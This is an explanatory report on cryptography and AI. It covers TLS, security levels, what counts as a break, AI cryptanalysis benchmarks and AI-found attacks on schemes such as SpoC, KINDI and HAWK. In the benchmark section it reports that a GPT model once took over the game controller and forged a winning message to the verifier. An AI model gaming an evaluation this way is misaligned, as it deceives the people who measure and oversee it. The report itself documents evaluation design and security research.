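# Cryptography and AI: how AI systems could break encryption, and whether an AI could hold a hidden backdoor

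## What encryption protects and what counts as a break

Cryptography uses mathematics to keep information secret, verify who sent it and detect any changes made in transit. Bank websites, private messengers, card payments and software updates all depend on it. They use a small set of building blocks called primitives, such as ciphers, hash functions and signature schemes. Almost no widely used primitive has been proven secure. People trust these primitives mainly because capable experts have tried for years to break them and failed. People now also use AI systems to try to break them. Matishak and Martin reported in *Feds* (2026) that US agencies warned in December 2026 that AI companies had made discoveries affecting cryptography in current use.

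### One connection to a bank

When a customer opens her bank's website, her browser and the bank's server run a protocol called Transport Layer Security (TLS) before any account data moves. Rescorla's *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* specifies the current version and assumes an attacker who completely controls the network and can read, drop, alter or insert any message. Even then, the customer should reach the real bank, nobody else should be able to read the traffic, and neither side should accept altered data. TLS does not hide how much data passes.

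The browser first sends a random number, a list of the ciphers it supports and a "key share", which is its half of a key exchange. A key exchange lets two parties who have never met agree on a secret while others listen. The oldest method, Diffie-Hellman, can be illustrated with small numbers. In this example, 23 and 5 are public. The browser picks a secret exponent, 6, computes 5^6, divides by 23 and sends the remainder, 8. The server does the same with the exponent 15 and sends 19. The browser then raises 19 to the power 6, the server raises 8 to the power 15, and both divide by 23 to get the same remainder, 2, which is their shared secret. An eavesdropper has seen 23, 5, 8 and 19. As far as anyone has shown, she needs one of the two exponents to get the 2, and finding an exponent from such a remainder is called the discrete logarithm problem. She can solve it by hand for 23, but no published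 method would let ordinary computers solve it in a practical amount of time for a well-chosen number of several hundred digits.

Elliptic-curve cryptography (ECC) replaces the remainders with points on a curve. The secret is a whole number a. The browser adds a fixed public point G to itself a times, using shortcuts that make this quick, and the resulting point, aG, is the key share. Common curves include P-256 and Curve25519. ECC is attractive because it gives the same protection with much shorter keys.

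Once the server has sent back its own key share, both sides can compute the shared secret, and they encrypt everything after that. But the browser doesn't yet know that it shares this secret with the bank. The server therefore sends a certificate, a file in which a certificate authority (an organisation whose own public key came with the browser) vouches that a particular public key belongs to the bank's address. It also sends a digital signature, which only the holder of a private key can make but anyone with the matching public key can check. RSA, one of the oldest signature schemes, depends on the difficulty of factoring large numbers; ECDSA depends on elliptic curves. The bank's signature covers all the messages exchanged so far, so if an attacker had swapped in her own key share, the signature would fail the browser's check.

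In practice, the server uses a hash function to compute a short digest of those messages, then signs the digest. A hash function turns input of any length into a fixed-length string, and nobody should be able to find two inputs that produce the same string. Both sides then send a message authentication code, a tag that only someone with the shared secret can compute, to confirm that they hold the same keys and saw the same messages.

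Finally, a symmetric cipher encrypts the account data, using the same key to encrypt and decrypt. AES is the usual choice and ChaCha20 the main alternative. TLS 1.3 allows them only as authenticated encryption, which also detects tampering.

All of this depends on random numbers. If an attacker can predict the secret exponents, the encryption fails however good the rest of it is. TLS also sends some random values unencrypted, and Rescorla warns that if the generator is faulty, an attacker may be able to use those values to work out its internal state and then the keys. Using separate generators for public and secret values gives some extra protection.

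Each connection uses new key shares, which provides forward secrecy. A thief who steals the bank's signing key next year can impersonate the bank from then on, but cannot read the sessions she recorded this year, provided both sides erased their temporary secrets. Forward secrecy does not protect against someone who learns to compute discrete logarithms. Both key shares crossed the network unencrypted, so a recording of an old session contains everything that attacker needs to decrypt it.

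### Bits of security

Cryptographers measure an algorithm's strength in bits. NIST, the US standards agency, defines an algorithm as having S bits of security if breaking it should take roughly 2^S basic operations, so each extra bit doubles the work.

AES with a 128-bit key has 2^128 possible keys, about 3.4 × 10^38. A machine that tried a billion billion keys a second would need almost eleven trillion years to try them all, and on average half that to find the right one. A shortcut that removed 40 bits would cut the work by a factor of about 1.1 trillion, rather than by about a third. The same machine could then try every remaining possibility in about ten years, or in 18 seconds if the shortcut removed 64 bits. With 40 bits removed, a hundred such machines would need about five weeks.

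The number of bits in a key is often larger than the number of bits of security. A 256-bit elliptic curve offers about 128 bits of security, because the best published general attack takes a number of steps near the square root of the number of points on the curve. RSA with a 2048-bit key offers about 112, because factoring methods are far better than trial and error. These figures reflect the best known attacks, so a better attack can suddenly lower them even if the systems using the keys haven't changed.

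Standards bodies plan for encryption to weaken somewhat over time. *Determining Strengths for Public Keys* (Orman and Hoffman, 2004) cited a 1996 recommendation of 90 bits and advised adding about two-thirds of a bit a year. For 2026, this rule gives 110 bits, close to the 112-bit minimum that TLS now sets for any cipher. The yearly increase accounts for steadily faster computers, but a mathematical discovery that removed 40 bits would cancel sixty years of increases at once.

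### When a scheme counts as broken

To a cryptographer, a break is any attack that takes less work than the design was meant to require, whether or not anyone could carry it out. For example, an attack that needs 2^126 operations breaks a cipher designed for 128-bit security, even though the machine described above would still need 2.7 trillion years to complete it. Researchers take such results seriously because the design has failed to meet its goal and because later attacks often build on earlier ones.

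An attack can be impractical for reasons other than time. It might need 2^100 blocks of text encrypted under a single key, which for AES is about 2 × 10^31 bytes, far more than any bank will ever send. It might also need an impossible amount of memory, or a machine that nobody has built. The lattice results that Anthropic published in November 2026 include an attack on certain structured lattices that requires such a machine. According to *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026), the attack would need a quantum computer and resources "of astronomical proportions" to threaten any deployed system.

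Much research also goes into deliberately weakened versions of ciphers. A cipher such as AES repeats a scrambling step, called a round, ten or more times, and cryptanalysts (people who look for attacks on the mathematics) try to break versions with fewer rounds. A successful attack on a reduced-round version does not break the full cipher, but it helps show how much security margin remains.

Attacks also differ in what the attacker gains. The worst outcome is key recovery, in which the attacker learns the secret key. An attacker may also be able to read some messages or forge a signature without learning the key. Theorists count even smaller gains as breaks. In one standard definition, encryption with an n-bit key is secure only if no efficient attacker can guess any single bit of a random message with probability better than 1/2 + ε(n), where ε(n) eventually shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n²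 or any other fixed power. Under this definition, even a small advantage over random guessing is a break if it does not shrink as the key gets longer.

What the attacker has to start with matters as much, and cryptographers distinguish several settings:

- In a ciphertext-only attack, she has nothing but intercepted encrypted text.
- In a known-plaintext attack, she also knows what some of it says. This is common, since web requests begin in predictable ways.
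- In a chosen-plaintext attack, she can get text of her own choosing encrypted under the victim's key. A malicious web page may manage this by making the customer's browser send requests to the bank.
- In a chosen-ciphertext attack, she submits altered encrypted messages and watches how the receiver reacts. Daniel Bleichenbacher's 1998 attack on a common form of RSA encryption worked this way.

A signature scheme is usually considered broken if an attacker who can obtain signatures on any messages she chooses can forge a signature on a new one. A modern cipher has to remain secure even when the attacker can choose plaintexts and see their encryptions, so an attack that needs chosen plaintexts still counts as a break. Whether the attack is a practical threat depends on how many chosen plaintexts it needs and whether a real system would encrypt them for the attacker.

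### Why almost nothing has a proof

One cipher, the one-time pad, is provably unbreakable. The sender writes the message as a string of bits and combines it with an equally long string of random key bits, flipping a message bit wherever the key has a 1. Every key is equally likely, so every message of that length is equally likely to produce the encrypted text, and no amount of computing helps an attacker. The one-time pad is hard to use because the key must be truly random, as long as the message, and never reused. If two messages share a key, combining the two encrypted texts cancels the key and leaves the messages combined only with each other. A bank would have to deliver to each customer, by some safe route, as many random bits as the two would ever exchange in messages.

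Practical ciphers use a short key to encrypt a lot of data, so they give up perfect secrecy, and someone with unlimited computing power could try every key. Their security depends on there being no fast way to search, which nobody knows how to prove. The obstacle is whether P equals NP, the best-known open question in computer science. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve quickly, and NP is the class whose solutions it can check quickly. *Impagliazzo's Five Worlds* (Andrews, 2011) explains the connection to cryptography. If a function f is easy to compute, then checking whether some x gives a result y is easy, so if P equals NP, finding such an x is easy too. There would then be no one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to undo, and cryptography needs them. A full proof that any short-key cipher is secure would therefore also prove that P differs from NP.

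Even that result would not be enough, because it concerns the hardest cases of a problem. A bank needs nearly every key its software generates at random to be hard to find.

Cryptographers can often give a reduction, a proof that anyone able to break a scheme could use the same method to solve some well-studied problem, such as computing discrete logarithms. Reductions let experts concentrate on a handful of problems instead of thousands of products. But the assurance holds only if the problem is in fact hard, and it covers only the attacker described in the proof, who usually cannot measure how long the server takes to reply. No one has found a reduction that ties the security of AES to a well-known hard problem.

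The rest of our confidence in encryption comes from experience. Goldwasser writes that confidence should come from a system's ability to withstand rigorous scrutiny, not from the absence of attacks, and Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) give much the same reason for testing their own models on cryptography. This is sensible, but such evidence is only as good as the people who attacked the system. Impagliazzo (1995) wrote in *A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity* that there is no theoretical reason why factoring or discrete logarithms should be hard. He attributed the belief that they are hard to researchers' failure to find a good method in some twenty years of work, during which the known methods had improved greatly.

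His paper is best known for describing five worlds, any of which might be ours. He illustrates them with a schoolteacher, Professor Grouse, who wants to humiliate the young mathematician Gauss by setting a problem that Grouse can solve and Gauss cannot. In Algorithmica, P equals NP for practical purposes, and Gauss can solve any problem Grouse sets. In Heuristica, hard problems exist but are hard to find, so Grouse gains little and cryptography is no better off than in Algorithmica. Pessiland has plenty of hard problems but no one-way functions, so Grouse can stump Gauss but does not know the answers either. Minicrypt has one-way functions, which are enough for symmetric encryption and digital signatures. Cryptomania is the only world where two strangers can agree on a secret in public, as the browser and the bank did.

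Most of the internet relies on public-key cryptography, which is possible only if we live in Cryptomania. If we live in Minicrypt instead, the bank could still sign messages, and it could still encrypt them if it gave each customer a secret key in advance, perhaps at a branch. TLS already has a mode for keys shared beforehand. Losing public-key cryptography would therefore be enormously disruptive, but people could still communicate secretly.

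Public-key cryptography is also more likely to be broken than symmetric encryption. Designers can make a symmetric cipher as messy as they like, but a public-key scheme needs a mathematical structure that only the key's owner can exploit, and people have found only a few of those. In 1995, when all the known candidates were related to RSA and Diffie-Hellman, Impagliazzo called the existence of public-key cryptography "fragile at best".

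A large quantum computer running the algorithm that Peter Shor published in 1994 could factor integers and compute discrete logarithms, which would break RSA, Diffie-Hellman and elliptic-curve cryptography. It would do much less harm to symmetric ciphers and hash functions. Post-quantum cryptography (PQC) runs on ordinary computers and is designed to replace the vulnerable schemes. Its main US standards, ML-KEM for key exchange and ML-DSA for signatures, are based on lattice problems, which involve regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions.

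Post-quantum cryptography (PQC), designed to resist quantum computers, may now also help protect against attacks found by AI. Anthropic and OpenAI say the weaknesses their models found do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which rely on different mathematics. That is a good reason to switch to those standards, but it does not guarantee they are secure. Like factoring, lattice problems have not been proven hard, and researchers have spent fewer years trying to break them.

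### Where attackers get in

An attack on the mathematics is the rarest kind and has the widest effects, because it works against everyone who uses the primitive, however careful they are. The fix is to replace the primitive everywhere.

Far more often, the problem is in the implementation, meaning the software and hardware that carry out the mathematics. A program can compute a flawless algorithm and still leak the key through a side channel, such as the time it takes to answer, or it may skip a check. Rescorla states that the protocol cannot prevent many common security mistakes and gives programmers a list of questions, including what they have done about timing attacks and whether they properly seed their random number generator. A software update usually fixes such a flaw.

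Attackers can also bypass the cryptography by targeting the people and machines that hold the keys. They may trick an employee, infect the customer's phone or copy the bank's private key from a badly guarded server. The remedy for a stolen key is to cancel it and issue a new one. Better ciphers don't protect someone whose phone an attacker controls, because the attacker can read the messages once the phone decrypts them.

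With any of these, it matters whether somebody planted the weakness. A latent weakness is a flaw that nobody planted, while a backdoor is a deliberate way around a system's security for whoever knows its secret. The two can look the same from outside. In two of the incidents behind Rescorla's warning about random numbers, an attacker could predict a generator's output. One was caused by a mistake in the Debian operating system's version of a widely used cryptographic library, which Debian's developers corrected in 2008. The other involved Juniper network equipment and a generator called Dual EC, whose design allows for a hidden master key.

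Such a master key is a trapdoor, a secret value that makes an otherwise hard problem easy for its holder. No one else can use a well-made backdoor of this type, even if they suspect it exists. A latent weakness has no owner, so anyone clever or persistent enough can find and use it. Anthropic and OpenAI say the flaws their models found are latent, because they lie in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed". While only a few people know of such a flaw, they can use it much like a backdoor, but they cannot stop others from finding and using it too. Goldwasser thinks it unsafe to assume that such discoveries will stay within a handful of AI laboratories, or within one country.

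## How AI systems search for attacks, and how often they succeed

Researchers first applied machine learning to modern ciphers by training small neural networks, each for one statistical task on one cipher. More recently, they have given general-purpose language models a cipher's source code and let them work as agents, which plan, write programs and run them with little human help. Agents produced nearly all the results of 2026, but the older networks still give the best idea of how much a machine can learn from encrypted data alone.

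### Early work: networks trained on one cipher

*CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, 2026) credits Aron Gohr with starting this line of work in 2019. Gohr studied Speck32/64, a small cipher that encrypts 32-bit blocks with a 64-bit key in 22 rounds. He encrypted pairs of plaintexts that differed in one chosen bit. A good cipher turns such a pair into two blocks with no visible relation, but after only a few rounds of Speck, a detectable relation remains. Gohr trained a network, called a "neural distinguisher", to tell these ciphertext pairs from pairs with unrelated plaintexts. It was right about 93% of the time after five rounds, 62% after seven and 51% after eight, compared with 50% for guessing.

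To recover the key, the attacker guesses the key material for the last round, undoes that round and runs the network on the result. A correct guess makes the pairs look less random. Gohr also found that the network's scores for wrong guesses depended on how those guesses differed from the right one, so his search could use those scores to choose better guesses. This cut the security of 11-round Speck to about 38 bits. The full cipher has twice as many rounds, and the network could barely tell the pairs from random data after eight. The best attack that Fluri and colleagues list for Speck32/64 uses conventional methods and reaches 14 rounds. It takes about 2^60.6 steps, which is not much better than trying all 2^64 keys.

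In 2022 Emily Wenger and colleagues tried something similar on learning with errors (LWE), the lattice problem behind ML-KEM. The secret in LWE is a list of numbers, s. The attacker sees many random lists a, each paired with a number b, which is the remainder when a·s plus a small random error is divided by a fixed number. Without the errors, ordinary algebra would give s. Wenger's group trained a transformer, the kind of network used in language models, to predict b from a. A network that can predict b even roughly must contain some information about s, and they extracted it by feeding in specially chosen lists and measuring how the predictions changed.

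Their secrets had at most 128 entries, all zeros apart from a few ones. A secret with 128 entries and four ones has only about 10.7 million possibilities, which a laptop can try one by one. The smallest version of ML-KEM has 512 entries, and most of them are not zero. Later papers reached larger sizes but still relied on unusually simple secrets. Other groups have trained networks to recover keys from a chip's power use, but that attacks the hardware and not the cipher.

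Researchers first tested language models as codebreakers by showing them encrypted text and asking for the message. Maskey, Zhu and Naseem (2025), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities*, used nine encoding and encryption methods, from the Caesar cipher, which shifts each letter along the alphabet, to RSA and AES. They cite a 2023 study in which models such as GPT-4 solved 77% of a set of simple ciphers. Professional cryptanalysts attack modern ciphers by studying their design rather than by inspecting encrypted text, and AI agents can do that too.

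### How an agent attacks a cipher

CryptanalysisBench is a set of standard tests that researchers at ETH Zurich, three other universities and Anthropic released in July 2026. In each test, an AI agent receives the source code and documentation of one published scheme and works on an isolated virtual computer with eight processor cores and 20 gigabytes of memory. A second isolated computer runs the "game controller", which generates the secret key and answers only the questions the rules allow. This separation stops the agent from reading the key out of memory.

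The agent reads the code, looks for a weakness and picks a security game, a formal contest with a defined winning condition. The goal may be to recover the key or to find a collision (two different inputs with the same hash). In a chosen-plaintext game, the agent submits two messages of equal length, the controller encrypts one chosen at random, and the agent must identify which one. The agent has two hours to send queries, run experiments and revise its approach. By the end, it must have written a script that wins the game without further help from the model.

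The benchmark then runs the script against freshly generated secrets, so an answer that fits only one key fails. For games that a guesser would win half the time, the script plays 20 rounds and must win at least 17, which guessing alone would achieve about 0.13% of the time. No person or model has to judge whether an argument sounds convincing. Agents can still try to cheat. In an early version of the benchmark, a GPT model took over the game controller and sent the verifier a forged message that it had won.

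Liu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Do Alice and Bob Dream of the Oracle?*, report that models left to themselves tend either to give up as soon as they read in an old paper that an approach is blocked, or to produce long derivations with subtle mistakes. Their system therefore has a "promoter" agent that argues that an attack exists and "referee" agents that try to refute its claims blind. It also shrinks each problem until the available computers can run the attack, so that the mathematics can be checked against a working example. In Naskrecki's *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis* (2026), agents propose and test attacks unaided, but a researcher decides whether the evidence amounts to a break.

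### What the benchmark found

CryptanalysisBench has 191 tasks, almost all of them entries in the four NIST competitions to choose a block cipher, a hash function, a cipher for small devices and a set of post-quantum schemes. The first tier has 49 schemes that people had already broken in practice. The second has 142, including AES, and Fluri and colleagues found practical published attacks on only four of them. Agents attacked the second-tier schemes at full strength and in three weakened versions, labelled easy, medium and hard. Each model had two attempts at every task, and the task counted as solved if either attempt succeeded.

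| Model | First-tier schemes broken (of 49) | Second-tier schemes broken at full strength | Second-tier schemes broken in at least one version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 32 | 6 | 24 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 36 | 8 | 37 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 37 | 9 | 29 |
| GPT-5.5 | 37 | 10 | 31 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 42 | 12 | 61 |

Three of the paper's authors work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The comparison also leaves out GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5, because their safeguards blocked the tests. GLM-5.2, which anyone can download, came last but still broke about two-thirds of the first tier.

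Progress has been fast. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, broke nine of the 49 first-tier schemes, and the smaller Haiku 4.5 broke none.

Together, the five models broke 14 second-tier schemes at full strength, but only two of these, SpoC and KINDI, had a real flaw in the design. In ten cases, the agent exploited a programming mistake in the designers' sample code. For example, a faulty routine in EMBLEM's code fills part of the public key with zeros. The other two schemes, LIMA and DAGS, had gaps in their specifications, so a programmer could follow the specification faithfully and still produce insecure software.

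Genuine cryptanalysis was more common against the weakened versions, mostly using textbook methods, but it quickly became rarer as the versions got harder. Mythos 5 broke 38 of the easy versions this way and about eight of the hard ones. The other four models each broke about one hard version.

When models failed on the first tier, they usually had an idea for an attack but couldn't turn it into a working program. They often identified the right weakness, then handed the equations to a general-purpose solver that never finished. When the researchers gave Mythos 5 sixteen hours instead of two, it broke 47 of the 49 schemes. One was SIKE, a post-quantum candidate that had reached the fourth round of NIST's competition before mathematicians broke it in 2022. No model had broken SIKE in two hours, and Mythos 5 needed almost nine.

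The extra time also raised its second-tier total from 61 schemes to 75. It turned 57 second-tier failures into successes, and the shorter run had already found the weakness in about 49 of those. The two-hour scores therefore understate what the model can do when given more time. But sixteen hours helped little with the hardest problem, because most of the nine additional full-strength breaks came from coding mistakes.

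### Two design flaws nobody had reported

SpoC is an authenticated cipher for small devices. It loads the key and a nonce (a number meant to be used only once) into an internal state, then scrambles the state with a fixed permutation. The permutation has no key of its own, so anyone who learns the whole state can reverse the scrambling, and security depends on keeping at least part of the state secret.

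Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5 each found that the 128-bit version skips an initial permutation when there is nothing to encrypt or authenticate. The attacker makes two requests with nonces of her choice, one for an empty message and one for a single block. From the two replies, she can work out the full state after one permutation. She then runs the permutation backwards and reads the key from the starting state. Earlier published attacks either worked only on versions with fewer steps or needed large amounts of data against the 64-bit variant. The new attack works on the complete cipher, and a longer permutation would not have stopped it.

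KINDI is a post-quantum scheme for sending someone a fresh secret key. To defend such schemes against chosen-ciphertext attacks, the receiver usually encrypts the decrypted result again and rejects the received ciphertext unless the new one matches it exactly. KINDI's designers left this step out to save time and offered a proof that it was unnecessary, because only one ciphertext could produce any given key.

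That claim is wrong because small changes to a ciphertext can leave the resulting key the same. Mythos 5 used the receiver's reactions to such changes to recover the private key. The missing check was an obvious place to look, but as far as Fluri and colleagues know, nobody had published a report of the mistake in the proof.

KINDI's proof may not be unusual in having a flaw. Aumasson (2026), in *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto*, describes asking language models to look for bugs in security proofs from that year's EUROCRYPT, a leading cryptography conference. The models found problems in most of the proofs he tried. A scheme can still be secure if its proof is faulty, but there is one less reason to trust it.

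### Did the models remember the attacks?

Every first-tier attack is public, so a model might have seen it in training. Fluri and colleagues read the record of each successful run to see where the attack came from. In about 78% of each model's first-tier breaks, the agent had exploited the design rather than a coding mistake. This doesn't show whether the agent worked out the attack or remembered it.

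In some cases it was clear whether a model was recalling a known attack. With FEAL-4, a cipher that textbooks use to teach cryptanalysis, the Claude models named the classic attack almost as soon as they opened the source code. GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 didn't mention it, and instead turned the cipher into equations and used a general-purpose solver to find the key. Other cases are less clear, partly because the instructions told agents to work from first principles. On two tasks Mythos 5 wrote that it "shouldn't recall the known attack but should analyze the code". A model following that instruction might present an attack it remembered as one it had derived.

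A better test is an attack that the models could not have seen. In May 2026, after the reported training cutoffs of all the models tested, Alex Biryukov and colleagues published an attack on the core of AIMer, a Korean post-quantum signature scheme. The attack applies when someone misuses the scheme by combining one secret with many different public values, called IVs. Each IV gives the attacker more equations about the secret, so the attack is harder with fewer IVs. Biryukov's group had a simple method that needed about 109 IVs and a much more sophisticated one that needed only 11.

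Six models tried it, including the older Opus 4.7. None rediscovered the sophisticated method that made the human result important, and none succeeded with 15 IVs or fewer. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 recovered the secret when given unlimited IVs. Mythos 5 and Opus 4.7 recovered it with 25 IVs by cancelling the secret between pairs of equations, a technique that is not in the published paper. The models were evidently doing some real cryptanalysis, since this technique reduces the number of IVs the simple approach needs from about 109 to about 24.

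The researchers also ran the test with a description of the published attack in the folder. Opus 4.8 went from 36 first-tier breaks to 45, mainly because it stopped choosing needlessly hard games. Sonnet 5 gained three and Mythos 5 only two. Mythos 5 still struggled with attacks it could look up, which suggests that its lead did not come mostly from memory.

### What the benchmark misses

Weakening a cipher by the right amount is difficult. Some ciphers have established reduced-round versions, but for most schemes the researchers asked Opus 4.8 to propose smaller parameters. Some of these versions were faulty. The weakened version of the hash function Twister ignored the later part of its input, so anyone could change that part without changing the digest. Faults like this accounted for eight or nine of each model's wins, mostly on easy versions. Fluri and colleagues count these wins separately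 from genuine attacks but include them in the headline totals.

A more serious gap is that the benchmark can only count attacks that finish running, which excludes much of academic cryptanalysis. The best attack on seven-round AES in the benchmark paper takes about 2^99 steps, so no computer can test a claimed improvement, and someone has to check the argument instead. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), a model called Claude Mythos Preview took a week to find a better attack on seven-round AES, and two researchers then spent nearly a month becoming confident it was correct.

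By comparison, the same model's attack on 13 of the 24 rounds of LEA, a standard cipher for small devices, needs fewer than 2^30 plaintexts and runs in under an hour on a desktop computer. The best previous attack on 13 rounds needed 2^98 pairs of plaintexts and 2^86 units of work. Because the new attack is practical to run, Anthropic could test it by choosing random keys and checking whether the attack recovered them. Fluri and colleagues suggest writing security games in the language of proof-checking software, which could verify attacks that need too much computation to run. Until somebody does that, the benchmark provides little evidence of how good models are at finding theoretical breaks.

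### Results since July

In July, models had beaten the hash function Blender and the post-quantum scheme LOCKER only through mistakes in the sample code. In November 2026, *Practical cryptanalysis with MiniMax's latest Internal Model* reported second-tier results from an unreleased model built by the Chinese company MiniMax, which broke the designs as well. The model found collisions in full-round Blender-256 in under three seconds. For LOCKER, it first repaired the code, then solved the underlying mathematical problem by shrinking a table that would have filled 42 petabytes to 58 megabytes. The attack recovers the shared secret in two seconds.

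The designs in actual use have held up better against these tests. In November, Liu and colleagues, most of them at Tsinghua University, reported 13 practical results on weakened versions of Keccak, the function behind SHA-3, and on hash functions made from AES. Running the AI models cost under $1,000, not counting the computers that carried out the attacks. The main result, a collision in a version of Keccak with six rounds and an 800-bit state, solves a public challenge open for fifteen years. SHA-3 uses 24 rounds and 1,600 bits. They also found a collision in a hash function built from seven-round AES in about nine seconds on a laptop. An attacker knows the key when AES is used this way, so the result is little evidence about the secrecy of encrypted messages.

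Newer and less-studied constructions seem more vulnerable. Naskrecki reported in August that eight published constructions failed at their stated parameters or lacked properties claimed for them. One was a commitment scheme, a digital version of a sealed envelope, but its sender could open the envelope to show any message. Each failure came from how the designers had built on a hard mathematical problem, and the problem itself was not broken. A company that has designed its own protocol should probably worry about this kind of failure before a break of AES.

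### Can AI read patterns in wrong decryptions?

Some writers go much further and claim that AI can recover messages from ciphertext by a kind of intelligent brute force. *AI Brute Force Cryptanalysis* (2026), a preprint posted in May, asserts that "no matter how hidden the pattern, AI will discern it", and that post-quantum cryptography will not help. Its abstract offers analogies as evidence: AI plays chess better than people, translates better and drives more safely than most. It reports no experiment, names no cipher broken this way and gives no success rate. It also cites the cryptographer Adi Shamir's remark that attackers would circumvent encryption, not crack it, but this doesn't support the claim, because recovering a message from its ciphertext would be cracking the encryption.

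An attacker could also decrypt a message with many wrong keys and use a neural network to look for traces of the right answer in the garbled results. This works on old ciphers. If a cipher replaces each letter with another, an attacker who has 20 of the 26 right gets nearly readable text and can improve her key a little at a time. With AES, changing a single bit of the key changes about half the bits of the output, in no recognisable pattern. A key with 127 of its 128 bits correct gives output that looks just as random as the output from a key with 64 correct. Without some sign that a guess is close, the network can't guide the choice of the next key, so the attacker has to try them all.

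Gohr's attack on Speck used information from wrong guesses, so it is the closest thing to real evidence for the claim. It worked because he had removed half the cipher's rounds. Anyone who thinks a network can do the same to full AES could show it by winning the chosen-plaintext game described above. Even 60% accuracy over a few thousand fresh trials would be a major result.

Aumasson, who helped design the hash function BLAKE3, gives a general reason to expect AI attacks to fail. Designers of symmetric ciphers and hash functions mix operations that do not fit together mathematically, so that no structure remains that would let an attacker describe the computation more simply. His argument is persuasive for those primitives, though it is weaker against an agent that studies the design than against a network that sees only the output. In July he went further, predicting that language models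 would not break any established cryptographic scheme. The December discoveries described in ABC News' *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (2026) make that prediction look doubtful for public-key schemes, which need such structure.

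## The attacks on HAWK and on seven-round AES

HAWK is a public-key signature scheme, so it needs the kind of mathematical structure that symmetric ciphers avoid. In 2026 Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that Anthropic had not released to the public, found a way to exploit that structure. Anthropic published the attack on 28 July, along with a faster attack on a weakened version of AES. The model did most of the work on both. Neither attack threatens any system in use, but the HAWK attack ended the scheme's chances of becoming a US standard.

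### A signature scheme built on a disguised grid

HAWK's designers wanted a small, fast signature scheme that would resist quantum computers. Its signatures are 555 bytes long, compared with 2,420 for the smallest version of ML-DSA, and signing needs only whole-number arithmetic. In May 2026, after 18 months of evaluation, HAWK became one of nine schemes in the third round of a competition for additional signature standards, according to NIST's *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures* (2026). The Hacker News (2026) reported that it was the only one of the nine based on lattices. In the discussion thread *Announcement of the 3rd Round Onramp Candidates* (2026), a participant quoted NIST's view that HAWK's relatively new security assumptions needed to be better understood.

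Those assumptions concern grids. The arrows (1, 0) and (0, 1) generate every point of an ordinary square grid, because you can reach any point by taking some number of steps along each. Less obvious pairs, such as p = (2, 1) and q = (1, 1), generate the same points. Suppose someone keeps the coordinates of p and q secret and publishes three numbers: the squared length of p (5), the squared length of q (2), and their inner product (2×1 + 1×1 = 3), which fixes the angle between them. Anyone can then calculate the length of any combination of p and q. For example, p − q has squared length 5 − 2×3 + 2 = 1. But they can't tell directly from the three numbers how p and q lie relative to the grid lines.

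Working that out is a case of the Lattice Isomorphism Problem, which is to find the rotation that turns one lattice into another of the same shape. With two arrows, an attacker can find the grid's perpendicular directions by trying combinations of the arrows until they find those of length 1. Trial and error is hopeless against HAWK-512, the smaller of the two versions meant for real use, because it has 1,024 dimensions.

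HAWK's public key is a table of such lengths and inner products, and its private key is the secret coordinates. To sign a message, the owner hashes it to a target point and uses the private key to find a lattice point unusually close to that target. Anyone can check the distance with the public key.

### What a symmetry gives away

An automorphism of a lattice moves it onto itself without changing any distances. For a square grid, these include quarter-turns and reflections. A half-turn, which reverses every arrow, is an automorphism of any lattice, so knowing it doesn't help an attacker. HAWK has a known set of such trivial automorphisms, which follow from its published design. Any other automorphism is called nontrivial and can reveal where the hidden grid lines are.

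One reflection turns the square grid upside down, sending (x, y) to (x, −y). It replaces the public arrow p with 3p − 4q and the public arrow q with 2p − 3q. An attacker who knew those two rules could use algebra to find the combinations of p and q that the reflection leaves unchanged, which are the multiples of p − q = (1, 0). She could also find the combinations it reverses, which are the multiples of p − 2q = (0, −1). These would give her the grid's two perpendicular directions, from which she could work out the secret coordinates.

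In HAWK, the vectors that a suitable symmetry leaves unchanged form a lattice with half as many dimensions as the original. The attacker still has to search this lattice, but the search is far easier. Van Gent and Pulles showed in *HAWK* (2025) that knowing one nontrivial automorphism would halve the scheme's bits of security. Pulles, a member of HAWK's design team, presented the result at NIST's conference that September (Pulles 2025, *Hawk*). At the time, nobody knew a practical way to find such an automorphism.

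In a set of slides, Pulles described two earlier attacks that HAWK had narrowly escaped. One solves a simpler form of HAWK's problem, with one row of numbers instead of two. The other works only if the scheme's number system fits inside the real numbers, and HAWK's does not.

### The symmetry that Claude found

The entries in HAWK's private key are polynomials in a symbol ζ, with the rule that ζ^n = −1, where n is 512 for HAWK-512. These polynomials form a number system with symmetries, which are ways of rearranging it that preserve addition and multiplication. In *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1* (2026), Straznickas and Weis report that every earlier attack they could find on this problem used complex conjugation, which replaces ζ with 1/ζ. The new attack replaces ζ with −ζ, which changes the sign of every odd power.

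If B is the private key and B′ is the same matrix after those sign changes, then V = B⁻¹B′ gives the attacker a nontrivial automorphism. She can't calculate V directly because she doesn't know B, but V satisfies linear equations whose coefficients come entirely from the public key. The whole-number solutions form a new lattice with n dimensions, compared with 2n for HAWK's own lattice. V is one of the shortest vectors in the new lattice. The attacker finds those shortest vectors, identifies V by checking which of its coefficients are odd, and uses it to recover a working private key.

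Finding the shortest vectors takes the most computation. The best methods search one part of the lattice at a time, and a common estimate of the work is 2^(0.292d), where d is the dimension of the largest part they must search. The attack reduces d by almost half.

| Version | Largest search, before and after | Cost of one search, before and after | Cost of the whole attack in logic gates, before and after |
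|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 | 211, 129 | 2^62, 2^38 | not given |
| HAWK-512 | 452, 257 | 2^132, 2^75 | 2^150, 2^108 |
| HAWK-1024 | 940, 513 | 2^274, 2^150 | 2^288, 2^182 |

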